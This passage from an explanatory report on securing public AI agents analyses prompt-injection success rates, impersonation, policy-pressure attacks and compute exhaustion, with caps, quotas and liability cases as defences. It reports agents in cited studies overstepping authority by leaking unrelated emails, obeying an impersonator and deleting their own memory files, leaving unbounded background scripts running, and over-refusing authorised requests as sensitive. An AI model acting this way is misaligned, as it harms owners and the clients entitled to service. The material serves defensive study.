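| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | 2026 | Direct | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (open-weight) | 2026 | Indirect | 25.8% |

The rows for Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash come from one benchmark. The rest come from different tests, so OpenAI's 2.87% and Anthropic's 0.1% aren't comparable. Even one model's score on one benchmark can change. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% at fifteen attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September its rate was 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

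The success rate depends even more on the attacker. Gray Swan also has an automated attacker, called Shade, which trains on the same scenarios that the test uses. In coding tasks, Shade got past Fable 5.1 in 9.26% of attempts, and a stronger version did so in 56.87%. The stronger version got past Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts. Anthropic regards these as stress tests, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and they risk detection each time they try. But a client of the repair shop can at least learn about the agent by talking to it.

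Fable 5.1's coding results depend heavily on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible hacking. In the first Shade test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Every successful attack went through it, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Shade had trained against earlier Claude models, so the comparison probably makes Fable 5.1 look more resistant than it is. Still, the filter meant to guard against hacking had increased exposure to Shade's attacks.

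The most optimistic result also comes from testing a whole product. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. In Anthropic's later set of 110 browser scenarios, Opus 5 again had no failures with the company's strongest safeguards on, but 2.09% of attack attempts succeeded without them. An operator who rents the model for their own agent can't count on a zero failure rate.

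### What happens when the attacker can try again

A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so a message that fails once may work the next time. A client can also reword the message after reading the reply.

Repeating an attack can make it much more likely to succeed. In 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5, indirect injection succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred. Narisetty and colleagues place these figures in a coding test with Shade, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes them only as results from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 0.047, that gives about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, both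 higher than the reported rates.

The attempts evidently weren't independent, probably because some targets are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed fifty times is probably facing a hard one. A crude model of this fits the numbers well. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is then 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

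The 37% may not be immune, because many other mixtures would also fit three numbers. Over a hundred attempts, a target that gives way once in ten thousand looks almost the same as one that never does. Other tests show the same pattern, however. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed on 17.8% of first attempts when it operated a computer through a graphical interface without safeguards. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure would have reached 79% by the eighth, but it was 78.6% after two hundred.

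The shop's owner runs one agent with one set of instructions and doesn't know whether it's among the hard targets. If it's one of the easier targets in the crude model, at least one of a hundred attempts will almost certainly succeed, and the average of 63% understates the danger.

Attacks on current models succeed much less often. Gray Swan recorded five successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success at that rate would be 1% after 15 attempts, which matches the published figure, 7% after 100 and 50% after 1,000. The last two are extrapolations, and the true figures would be lower if targets differ as they did for Opus 4.5. At GPT-6 Sol's 0.01% rate for direct injection, a client would need about 7,000 independent attempts for an even chance of success, which few people would type by hand but a script could send.

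The success rate also determines whether an attack is worth attempting. If an attempt at a $100 refund succeeds 0.01% of the time, the attacker earns one cent per attempt on average. If the shop's small model failed against its clients as often as Qwen2.5-7B failed against planted instructions, the attacker would earn about $26 per attempt.

Anthropic's point about detection holds only if someone is watching for attacks. The repair shop's clients don't need an account, so a person who has failed twenty times can come back looking like a new customer. David C recommends keeping detailed logs, including failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. At the repair shop, several refused refunds in one evening might be the owner's only warning.

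## What happens when a client asks for an action the operator never meant to offer?

A client can get something they have no right to without attacking the agent's instructions. Suppose someone writes to the repair shop, gives a booking number, and politely asks to move the booking to Friday. The owner wants the agent to agree if the booking is theirs, but refuse if it belongs to a neighbour. Nobody could tell which case it is from the message, and if the agent moved the neighbour's booking, the log would show an ordinary change of date.

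The right answer depends on identity (who is asking), authority (what that person is entitled to) and content (what the words say). The shop's agent reads the content well enough but has little evidence of identity, because a booking number identifies a booking rather than a person. Proof of identity doesn't establish authority either. A customer can prove that a booking is theirs and still have no right to a refund, because the shop never cancelled the repair. Pai and Xian (2026) make this point in *FraudBench*, a test of banking agents, when they write that "authentication is not authorization". Some requests need no proof of identity, since anyone may ask when the shop opens.

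### What the model learns about the sender

Many agents run on software that gives the model almost no information about who a sender is or what they are allowed to do. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related programs to see which facts about a sender reach the model. None of the four gives the model a stable user ID or a list of what the user may do. OpenClaw checks whether the sender is the owner, but uses the result only to restrict a few tools to owners. IronClaw keeps a stable ID for other purposes but removes it before the text reaches the model. SecLawAI passes on a chat number and a first name, which nobody has verified and many people share.

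OpenClaw's maintainers closed a report of this behaviour as "not planned", which fits their stated design for one trusted operator. When the same software runs a public agent, the model has to infer who is writing.

Training doesn't prepare models well for this job either. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that the usual training format has a single user role. When several people write to one agent, the software has to merge their messages into that role and label each one with the speaker's name. They tested 26 models on tasks that included guarding a salary database, where an HR director may see the figures and an engineer may not. Privacy breaches increased as the conversation went on. The repair shop's clients each write in a separate conversation, but the agent's tools can reach everyone's bookings, so its model also has to control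 who can access what.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when people with no authority over six AI agents spent two weeks asking them for things. The researchers set up the agents in February 2026 with OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine, which ran day and night. Four of the agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and used Discord, a group messaging service. They could run any command on their machines, sometimes with administrator rights, and could rewrite their own instruction files.

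Each agent had an owner, who configured it and could change its permissions. Everyone else who wrote to it was a non-owner. Twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents however they liked.

The agents did most of what non-owners asked. Doug and Mira listed, created and transferred files and ran commands for a researcher who wasn't their owner, without their owner's involvement. The agents generally complied with any request that didn't look harmful, even when it had no evident purpose and didn't benefit the owner. Doug refused to arrange a meeting with its owner, but revealed the owner's private email address while refusing.

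The largest disclosure came from an agent called Ash. A researcher complained to it about a lost email and pressed it to hurry. Ash returned a file of 124 email records, with senders and subject lines, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. It then supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

In another case, the team planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in the mailbox of a fictional owner. The agent in charge of the mailbox, Jarvis, refused when a non-owner asked for the Social Security number. When the non-owner asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with nothing removed. Only the first request contained an alarming phrase. The non-owner had no more right to the email than to the number inside it, so checking the requester's authority would have stopped both requests.

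In the most destructive case, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner by copying the owner's Discord display name. In the channel where the researcher and Ash had already been talking, Ash noticed that the user ID didn't match the owner's and refused to cooperate. But in a new private channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation and accepted the name. It then deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and the impostor changed Ash's name and reassigned administrative access. Several researchers had already tried to impersonate the owner and failed.

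Other non-owners got agents to act against their owners without impersonating anyone. One asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting an email, so it wiped its own mail setup, but the email remained in the mailbox on the provider's website. Ash had also named another researcher in a public post without permission, and that researcher got one concession after another from it until it agreed to leave the server. It stayed only because its owner intervened. Non-owners also got agents to tie up computing time and fill storage.

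### What the agents refused

Shapira and colleagues also report attempts that failed. One agent refused to pass a malicious message on to other agents, including a version hidden in an image. It also resisted more than fourteen variations of another attack that used fake system settings and tags. Ash wouldn't forge the sender of an email, even after several assurances that it was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had disclosed the planted emails, refused to alter the mail server's records directly.

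Doug and Mira both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But their check was weak because they asked for confirmation through the same Discord account that the email said an impostor controlled, and treated the reply as proof.

Mostly, the agents refused requests that looked like attacks and granted those that looked like office work. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, found something similar in 205 test cases on six agent programs. Requests to look around a system, such as listing its accounts or services, succeeded more than 65% of the time on average, because they resemble routine administration. Later steps, such as sending data out, succeeded less often on average.

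The agents were inconsistent about which requests they granted. When a researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied, although both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Doug then warned Mira about the researcher, and Mira said it would stop granting such requests. The team couldn't find the new policy in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond that conversation.

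These cases were meant to show that such failures happen, and one example of each is enough for that. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the team didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also don't allow a fair comparison of models. The email disclosures and the impersonation all involved agents running on Kimi K2.5, but nobody put the same requests to every agent under controlled conditions.

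### How much was the set-up to blame?

Shapira and colleagues divide the failures into contingent ones, which better engineering could probably fix, and fundamental ones, which may need a different kind of design. They count the model's inability to separate instructions from data as fundamental. They also stress that the agents had no "stakeholder model", meaning a reliable representation of whom they served, whom else they were dealing with and what they owed to each. The agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. The team accepts that the boundary between the two categories is blurred and that some problems are partly contingent and partly fundamental.

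Their set-up makes the two hard to separate, because almost nothing restricted what the model could do on the machine. The team acknowledges on the study's website that it went against OpenClaw's advice by giving untrusted people direct access to the agents. A stricter set-up would have prevented much of the damage without improving the models. If the mail tool had returned only the requester's own messages, Ash couldn't have released the other records, whether or not it believed the researcher's story. If ordinary software had compared user IDs before running a privileged command, the borrowed display name would not have worked. The team says that giving an agent its owner's permanent ID would partly solve the problem on Discord, though this would be harder across several services.

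The repair shop's agent can't run commands or rewrite its own instructions, so most of the study's destructive cases couldn't happen there. The damage in the study therefore seems to have depended largely on how its agents were set up, even if the confusion behind it is fundamental. A strict set-up helps less when a client's rights depend on facts that aren't in any database. If the mechanic cancelled a repair by phone and wrote nothing down, neither the model nor a permission rule can distinguish an honest claim about it from a false one.

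Siu and colleagues measured how much of the confusion comes from missing information. They wrote 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair have the same request, document and tool, but one fact differs, such as whether the user has permission to see a client's files. That fact makes the request right in one scenario and wrong in the other. A model passes only if it acts when the request is right and doesn't when it is wrong, so a model that always refuses or always complies scores zero.

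Without the deciding fact, the two requests in each pair were identical to the model, so it could pass only by luck. Ten models passed an average of 5.8% of the pairs and carried out both requests in 55%. Tossing a coin for each request would have passed 25%. The models did worse because they usually gave the same answer to the same text.

When the software supplied a list of the user's permissions and labeled each document with its author, the models passed 49%. The lack of a stakeholder model was therefore partly due to missing facts that the software could have provided. The repair shop could also provide such facts by verifying a client's email address and adding the bookings linked to that address to the context.

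Even with those facts, the models carried out both requests in about 14% of pairs and failed to complete 37% of the authorised requests. The reason they gave most often for not acting was that the material was sensitive, such as HR data, although the user had permission to use it. Jarvis had made the opposite mistake because it too judged a request by its content rather than by whether the person had the authority to make it. Siu and colleagues conclude that ordinary software should make these decisions.

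They ran each scenario once, in April and May 2026, and the developers of several of the models have since released stronger ones. They also assumed the software had correctly verified every user, and they left out users who try to persuade the model to agree.

### Customers who press for an exception

Three other tests do include customers who press for something that the company's policy forbids.

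*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* reports a test by IBM researchers in which simulated customers asked an airline's agent for things its policy forbade, such as changing a ticket that allowed no changes. Against GPT-4o, customers who asked and persisted succeeded 42.5% of the time. Those who used a well-known jailbreak, a text meant to switch off a model's restrictions, succeeded 35% of the time, and those who used emotional pressure succeeded 50% of the time. Customers who had studied the policy and planned their story around it succeeded 70% of the time, or 83.8% with three tries per request.

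The test had only 20 airline scenarios with four runs each, so the gap between simply asking and the jailbreak (34 successes against 28) could be chance. Still, the jailbreak evidently added little. In a separate set of 30 retail scenarios, the agent was just supposed to authenticate the customer before any sensitive action. Attackers got past this rule 6.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 46.7% with a Qwen model. These models date from 2024, and current ones probably follow such a simple rule more reliably.

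*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, with 100 scripted attempts to push customer service agents past their policies. Of the ten kinds of customer service covered, airline support was the easiest to push. The agents had no tools and the test covered only their first reply, so it measured promises rather than actual payouts. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also did the grading, so each graded some of its own replies.

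Pai and Xian gave their banking agents 17 tools and had a simulated caller try to defraud them over a whole conversation. They ran 107 tasks once on each of four models. The share of safe outcomes ranged from 49.5% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, to 64.5% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The table combines the four models' results for each kind of attempt.

| What the caller attempted | Safe outcomes |
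|---|---|
| Getting round card freezes, locks and limits | 30 of 36 (83%) |
| Obtaining data they had no right to | 28 of 36 (78%) |
| Prompt injection | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Using false authority, urgency or sympathy | 27 of 36 (75%) |
| Applying with an invented or blended identity | 25 of 36 (69%) |
| Taking over somebody's account | 24 of 36 (67%) |
| Using stolen personal details | 20 of 36 (56%) |
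| Making a refund claim that the account contradicts | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Making a payment that a scammer had talked them into | 14 of 36 (39%) |
| Trying again after a failure or an admission, in several steps | 25 of 68 (37%) |
| Moving money for launderers | 5 of 36 (14%) |

The agents handled prompt injection much better than they handled false refund claims, which are the closest case here to the repair shop's problem. They did worst on money laundering, where each transfer can look like ordinary banking.

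To catch a multi-step attempt, the agent needs to know what the client said or did earlier. A bank may allow a transfer between a customer's own accounts, but not after the customer has admitted that the money belongs to someone else. At the repair shop, a client might mention that they missed their appointment, learn that this rules out a refund, and return an hour later to say that the shop cancelled it. If the agent starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones, it won't know about the admission, just as Ash had no record of its earlier suspicions in the new channel.

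Pai and Xian, who work for the AI software company LeanMCP, call their results preliminary. A small language model graded the transcripts, and the reported runs didn't check the tool calls separately. An agent could therefore block a fraud but fail for giving the wrong reason, or make a forbidden transfer and still pass. The test also had no honest customers, so an agent that refused everyone might have scored well. The agents received the relevant policy documents. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find them among 698, its safe outcomes fell from 64.5% to 51.0%, though this matters less to a shop whose rules fit on a page.

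Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) covers 6,864 runs in which a user had allowed an agent some actions and not others. The agents exceeded their permissions in about 19% of runs, and more reasoning before acting made almost no difference. In matched comparisons, they exceeded their permissions more often under harmless pressures (23.5%) than under malicious injection (17.6%).

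Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs compared with 21.6% for the rest. A public agent can't copy this by consulting the client, because the client may not have the authority to approve the action. It would have to ask the operator, but the repair shop's agent has no tool for handing a case to a human.

### Who pays for the agent's mistake

When an agent harms its owner at a stranger's request, the blame could fall on the stranger, the owner, the developers of the agent software or the company behind the model. Shapira and colleagues list all of these, and the agent itself, without choosing between them. A published decision covers one common situation, in which a business's chatbot misleads an honest customer.

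The case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy didn't allow applications after travel. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that its reply linked to a page with the correct policy.

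Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot, and wrote that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and loses money as a result. The airline had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

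The decision has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, observes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. It also relied on terms in its contract without supplying a copy, so the tribunal never decided whether well-drafted terms could protect an operator.

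But the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on the technology, and would apply at least as well to an agent that writes its own replies. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a more recent survey by a trade publication, reports that courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to pay for policies that their chatbots invent. If the repair shop's agent tells an honest customer that a refund is due, the owner may not be able to disown the promise.

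A client who lied to get the promise would have a much weaker claim, because Moffatt won by showing reasonable reliance on what the chatbot said. That would help the owner refuse a refund, but if the agent had already paid it, the owner would have to recover the money from someone whose name they might not know.

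## How can a client use up the operator's compute, and what limits it?

A client can harm the repair shop just by sending messages, even without obtaining a refund or another customer's details. Each message uses compute, which either costs the shop money or delays everyone else. The client needn't break any rule, since a long, friendly chat about brake pads occupies the GPU just as a booking does.

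### Where the cost arises

Output costs more per token than input, because the model can process many input tokens at once but has to produce its output one token at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50.

Many models also reason in writing before they answer, and providers charge for that text as output even if the client never sees it. A response from GPT-6 Astra at its limit of 128,000 tokens would cost $6.40. The model also accepts a context of about a million tokens, and its provider charges double for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so reading a million-token message once would cost about $20.

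An open request also occupies GPU memory. The model server keeps intermediate results for every token in the context so that it doesn't recompute them for each new token. A model of the repair shop's size might have 32 layers and store 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer, or about 131 kB per token. A context of 10,000 tokens would need 1.3 GB, and one of 77,500 tokens about 10 GB, which is more than the model's parameters need at 8-bit precision.

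Each tool call adds another model pass. If the agent can write files or schedule jobs, these may keep using the operator's disk and processor after the client has left.

OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers most of these ways to use up compute. It lists floods of messages of varying length, messages that keep exceeding the context window, unusually demanding queries, and denial of wallet (running up the operator's bill through heavy use). It also lists three ways of copying a model or extracting its parameters through queries, which matter little to the repair shop because anyone can already download its model. The entry has no category for files and jobs that an agent leaves behind.

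### What fifty steps cost

The cost of a conversation grows faster than its length, because the model rereads everything on every pass. Call each pass a step. Let *c* be the number of tokens in the starting context and *d* the number that each step adds. The model reads *c* tokens on the first step, *c* + *d* on the second and *c* + 2*d* on the third. Over *k* steps it reads

*k*·*c* + *d*·*k*(*k* − 1)/2

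tokens. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, derive the same formula in a study of attacks on agents' running costs.

Suppose the shop's system prompt, tool descriptions and first message come to 4,000 tokens, and each step adds 1,500. The model processes a total of 35,000 tokens over five steps and about 2.04 million over fifty, which is 58 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps.

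Providers reduce this cost by caching, or keeping the results for text they have recently processed. Anthropic charges at most 10% of the normal input price to reread cached text, and 2.5% for Fable 5.2. Storing the text for five minutes adds 25% to the price of reading it the first time. The table shows what the shop would pay for input if it rented a model. It includes Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic listed at $1 per million input tokens in October 2025.

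| Model | Input price per million tokens | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 50 steps with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | $0.15 | $0.005 | $0.02 | $0.31 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $0.035 | $0.11 | $2.04 | $0.29 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.28 | $0.86 | $16.30 | $1.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $0.35 | $1.08 | $20.38 | $2.93 |

If the model wrote 300 of the 1,500 tokens at each step, its output would add $0.60 to the cost of fifty steps on Fable 5.2.

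Moving a repair from Thursday to Friday took three steps, which would cost about 13 cents on Fable 5.2 without caching. A cap of ten steps leaves plenty of room for that and reduces the highest possible cost of a request from $16.30 to $0.86. If somebody sent a hundred of the longest possible requests overnight, the shop would pay $86 instead of $1,630.

The step cap has to apply to the whole conversation. If a ten-step cap restarts with every message, a client can reach fifty steps by sending five messages, and the model will still reread the accumulated text. In five separate conversations of ten steps each, the model would read about 540,000 tokens, roughly a quarter as many as in a single conversation of fifty steps.

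Caching also narrows the cost gap between short and long conversations. With caching, fifty steps on Fable 5.2 cost about 11 times as much as five, compared with 58 times without it. But the discount lapses when a client takes more than five minutes to reply, as honest customers often do.

The choice of model affects the cost as much as the cap does. On rented Ministral 3 8B, 100 conversations of 50 steps each would cost about $31 without a cap.

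### A bill or a queue

Denial of wallet is older than language-model agents. Zhang and colleagues trace the term to work on serverless computing, where a cloud company runs a customer's code on demand and charges for each use. An attacker can hurt the owner of such a service by running up the bill, without stopping the service.

At the repair shop, a flood of messages adds only to the electricity bill. If the GPU drew 350 watts around the clock, it would use 8.4 kilowatt-hours a day, costing $1.68 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The flood does more harm by keeping customers from getting through.

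If each step takes the GPU five seconds, a request that joins the back of a full queue of 512 waits about 43 minutes with Ollama's default settings. A booking change joins the queue three times, once for each step, so the customer waits more than two hours if the queue stays full. Someone who only wants free computing power can get it more easily from the open model servers that scanners have found, but a badly written program or a person with a grudge against the shop could also fill the queue.

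### A nine-day conversation and a full mail server

The more serious damage may not appear in token bills, as two cases from the two-week study of six OpenClaw agents show. Shapira and colleagues tried four times to get agents stuck in a loop.

In one case, a researcher who wasn't the owner asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to monitor a file that each check would modify. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced that the setup was complete. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash said that they would waste resources and that the scripts would be difficult to stop later, but it left both scripts running.

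The longest loop began when a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Even if the agents wrote all of them, those tokens would cost $2.40 at Fable 5.2's output price. The cost would be higher if the count leaves out the text they reread before each reply, but it was probably still low. Flux also scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. A job like that, or Ash's two scripts, can keep using the owner's server after the conversation ends, and a token limit wouldn't necessarily stop it.

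In the other case, a researcher sent about ten emails with attachments of roughly 10 MB each, and the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped working. The attachments came to about 100 MB, while each agent's machine had 20 GB of storage. The researcher had also asked Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations, and both agents kept a growing file for her without telling their owner.

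The repair shop's agent can't write files, schedule jobs or receive email, which rules out most of the ways a client could use up the operator's compute. It could still get into an endless exchange with a client that is itself an agent and answers every message. A limit on messages per conversation would end the exchange.

### How far researchers have raised the cost

*Clawdrain* (2026) describes early research on exhausting a language model's compute as focused on a single model call. Researchers found inputs that produced abnormally long answers, or planted difficult decoy problems in retrieved text so that the model reasoned for longer. More recent work targets an agent's whole loop. Shapira and colleagues cite experiments in which prompt injection got agents into endless loops of actions in more than 80% of attempts.

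Hostile tools cause the largest relative increases in compute use. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious tool server raised one model's token use to an average of 57,255 per query, 658 times its normal level. This implies a normal level of only about 87 tokens, which partly explains the large multiple. Another model averaged 81,830 tokens per query but still completed the task in 96.2% of cases, compared with 98.1% normally, so an operator who checked only the final answers would have noticed almost no difference.

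Zhang and colleagues report an even larger multiple. In one of their 243 core sessions, the model read 14,293 times as many tokens over the whole session as in its first call. But the average attack session cost $0.82, compared with $0.014 for an ordinary one, and the most expensive attack cost $3.40. An attacker would need many sessions to do serious financial damage at those prices, so the number of sessions a client can start matters a great deal.

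Smaller multiples can come from less suspicious behaviour. *OverServe* (2026) measured a case in which an agent made 42 tool calls, 38 of them to check a status, for an amplification of 8.4 times. The status reports were true. Zhang and colleagues also describe a test in *Clawdrain* in which a tampered add-on for OpenClaw raised token use six- or sevenfold. They describe a separate search that found 36 resource-exhaustion flaws across 16 of 20 open-source agents.

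Most of these figures apply to the repair shop only indirectly, because a stranger can't replace its tools' results, except for the text in booking fields, which a length limit would bound. The ThinkTrap study is more relevant to a hostile client. In it, Zhang and colleagues got long outputs from commercial models using only ordinary access, and separately slowed a self-hosted model server in a controlled test.

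### Caps on a single request

A size cap rejects long messages before the model reads them. The shop could allow 2,000 tokens, which is well over a thousand words. Few customers would exceed that, though someone pasting in a long email thread would have to shorten it. An output cap limits how much the model may write, including its reasoning. If that cap is too low, the model may run out of tokens partway through a tool call or the answer to a complicated question.

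Step caps are harder to set because honest tasks vary so much in length. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured customer-service tasks on τ²-bench, the simulated-customer test described at the start. With Qwen3.8-Flash, retail and airline tasks used about 93,000 and 95,000 tokens on average, and telecom tasks used 277,000. The formula above, with the shop's values for *c* and *d*, converts those averages to roughly nine steps for retail and airlines and seventeen for telecom. The test's contexts differed from the shop's, so the comparison is rough, but a ten-step cap that suited an airline could cut off many telecom customers.

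Zhang and colleagues found that a cap set too low can stop honest tasks. A limit of five consecutive tool steps interrupted all 60 honest tasks that needed eight to twelve steps. In another test, a spending limit of $0.10 per session stopped 9 of 24 tasks, each after the agent had completed nine of its ten verified milestones, so the operator paid for nearly all the work and the client got no result. The agent completed 22 of the 24 tasks when the software instead released up to $0.16 as it verified progress, compared with 13 under the fixed limit. The higher ceiling may account for much of the improvement.

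A time limit also bounds loops in which a tool is slow or never responds. But if the clock runs while a request waits in the queue, a flood of requests will make honest clients' requests time out before the model has read them. The shop could avoid this by starting the clock when the GPU begins work on a request.

Stopping an agent partway can also leave a job half done. If the shop's agent issues a refund but reaches its limit before telling the customer, the customer may ask again and the agent may pay twice. Chen and colleagues handle this by having the software check the records before any retry and refuse to repeat an action whose outcome it can't establish.

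Their design gives each part of a task a one-time token allowance, estimated from normal runs. Before every call to the model, software outside the agent reserves the most tokens the call could use, and it blocks the call if too few remain. Retrying doesn't renew the allowance. A separate, fixed reserve lets an interrupted task resume. The table gives the results for Qwen3.8-Flash with no attack and under three attacks at their highest intensity, all of which used hostile tool results.

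| Condition | Tokens per task without budgets | Tokens per task with budgets | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 | 179,800 | None |
| Clutter that stays in the context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| Oversized tool results | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| Repeated errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The budgets did not lower the success rate when there was no attack. They saved a lot of compute when the attack used oversized results, but very little when it used repeated errors. Honest users needed the reserve. Without it, the agent completed only 21 to 31% of tasks under the three attacks, averaged over all intensities, compared with 55 to 64% with it.

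An operator can also reduce *d*, the text that each step adds, by shortening old tool results. Zhang and colleagues found that keeping every result in full raised the average cost by 21 to 36% compared with deleting or summarising old ones. With deletion, however, the agent completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, compared with 10 or 11 with summaries, depending on the provider. The repair shop's software could keep just the date, status and booking number from a long record.

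The operator usually has to add these limits. Zhang and colleagues audited 95 public code repositories for connecting agents to tools and found that 17 enforced at least one of the four kinds of limit they looked for, and only one limited cost. The operator also has to put the limits in ordinary software. OWASP's *Input threats* specifies that containers, gateways or the surrounding program should enforce an agent's quotas, rather than the agent itself. Ash's scripts are an example of why. A guardrail that calls its own model needs a cap too, which is why the defending model in *SHIELD* (2026) has a tight token limit.

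All these caps apply to one request or task. A client of a public agent can simply start another.

### Quotas depend on identity

A quota limits how much each client may use in a given period. The most that clients can cost the operator in that period is the number of identities times the quota times the cost of the largest request. If the shop rented Fable 5.2 and allowed each client twenty requests a day, each capped at ten steps, one client could cost it at most $17.20 a day in input, and someone with a hundred identities could cost it up to $1,720 a day.

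A quota on each identity limits total use only if identities are hard to get. If they are free, as new chat sessions and throwaway email addresses are, one person can collect as many quotas as they like, which security engineers call a Sybil attack. OWASP acknowledges the problem and suggests making accounts harder to create, for example with identity verification or a CAPTCHA, though each obstacle also turns away some honest people.

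Where there are no accounts, OWASP suggests using network addresses or device characteristics instead. But an address doesn't reliably identify one person, since an attacker can rent many and everyone in a library or on the same mobile network may share one. A heavy user can then exhaust the quota for everyone else at that address.

Bookings give the repair shop a better basis for quotas, because each one represents a real appointment and the agent can't create them. A client who confirms a code sent to the email address on a booking could get a personal quota, while everyone else would share a smaller allowance. A flood of anonymous messages could then use up only the shared allowance, though people who hadn't booked yet would be unable to use the agent once it ran out.

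Quotas also slow down attacks that depend on repetition, though they don't stop a message that works the first time. A direct injection against GPT-6 Sol needs about 7,000 attempts for an even chance of success. At one message a minute, a single identity would take nearly five days to make that many, which gives the owner time to notice.

### Sharing one GPU

A concurrency cap limits how many requests the server handles at once. It prevents open requests from using up the GPU's memory, and it works best with a cap on context length. If the shop had 12 GB free after loading the model, it could hold nine contexts of 10,000 tokens or four of 20,000, but only one of 77,500. The concurrency cap also means that honest clients have to wait when the server is busy. A separate cap for each client stops one person from taking every slot, provided the server can identify that person.

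With fair queuing, the server keeps a separate line for each client and takes one request from each in turn. Suppose one client sends 500 requests just before ten others send one each. In a single line, the ten would wait behind all 500. With fair queuing, each of the ten waits for about ten requests at most. The heavy client still gets all the spare capacity when nobody else is waiting, so fair queuing restricts honest clients much less than a strict quota does.

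The server should allocate clients' turns by GPU time rather than by number of requests, since the model reads 58 times as much in a fifty-step conversation as in a five-step one. The server can do this by returning to the queue after every step, but long, legitimate jobs then take longer to finish.

Fair queuing also fails when clients can create identities for free. If the heavy client appears as 500 different people, the server gives each of them a turn, and the ten honest clients together get about 2% of the GPU. The shop could reserve half of its capacity for clients with a confirmed booking. An attacker without a booking couldn't use that half, however many identities they created.

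### Spending ceilings can close the service

A ceiling on total spending works even if the operator doesn't know who the clients are. If the shop rented a model and set a limit of $10 a day, it would know its largest possible bill in advance. Spending can exceed the limit if the software checks the total only between calls. Zhang and colleagues constructed a trace in which a session with a $0.10 limit reached $0.105. Chen and colleagues avoid this by reserving the maximum cost before each call.

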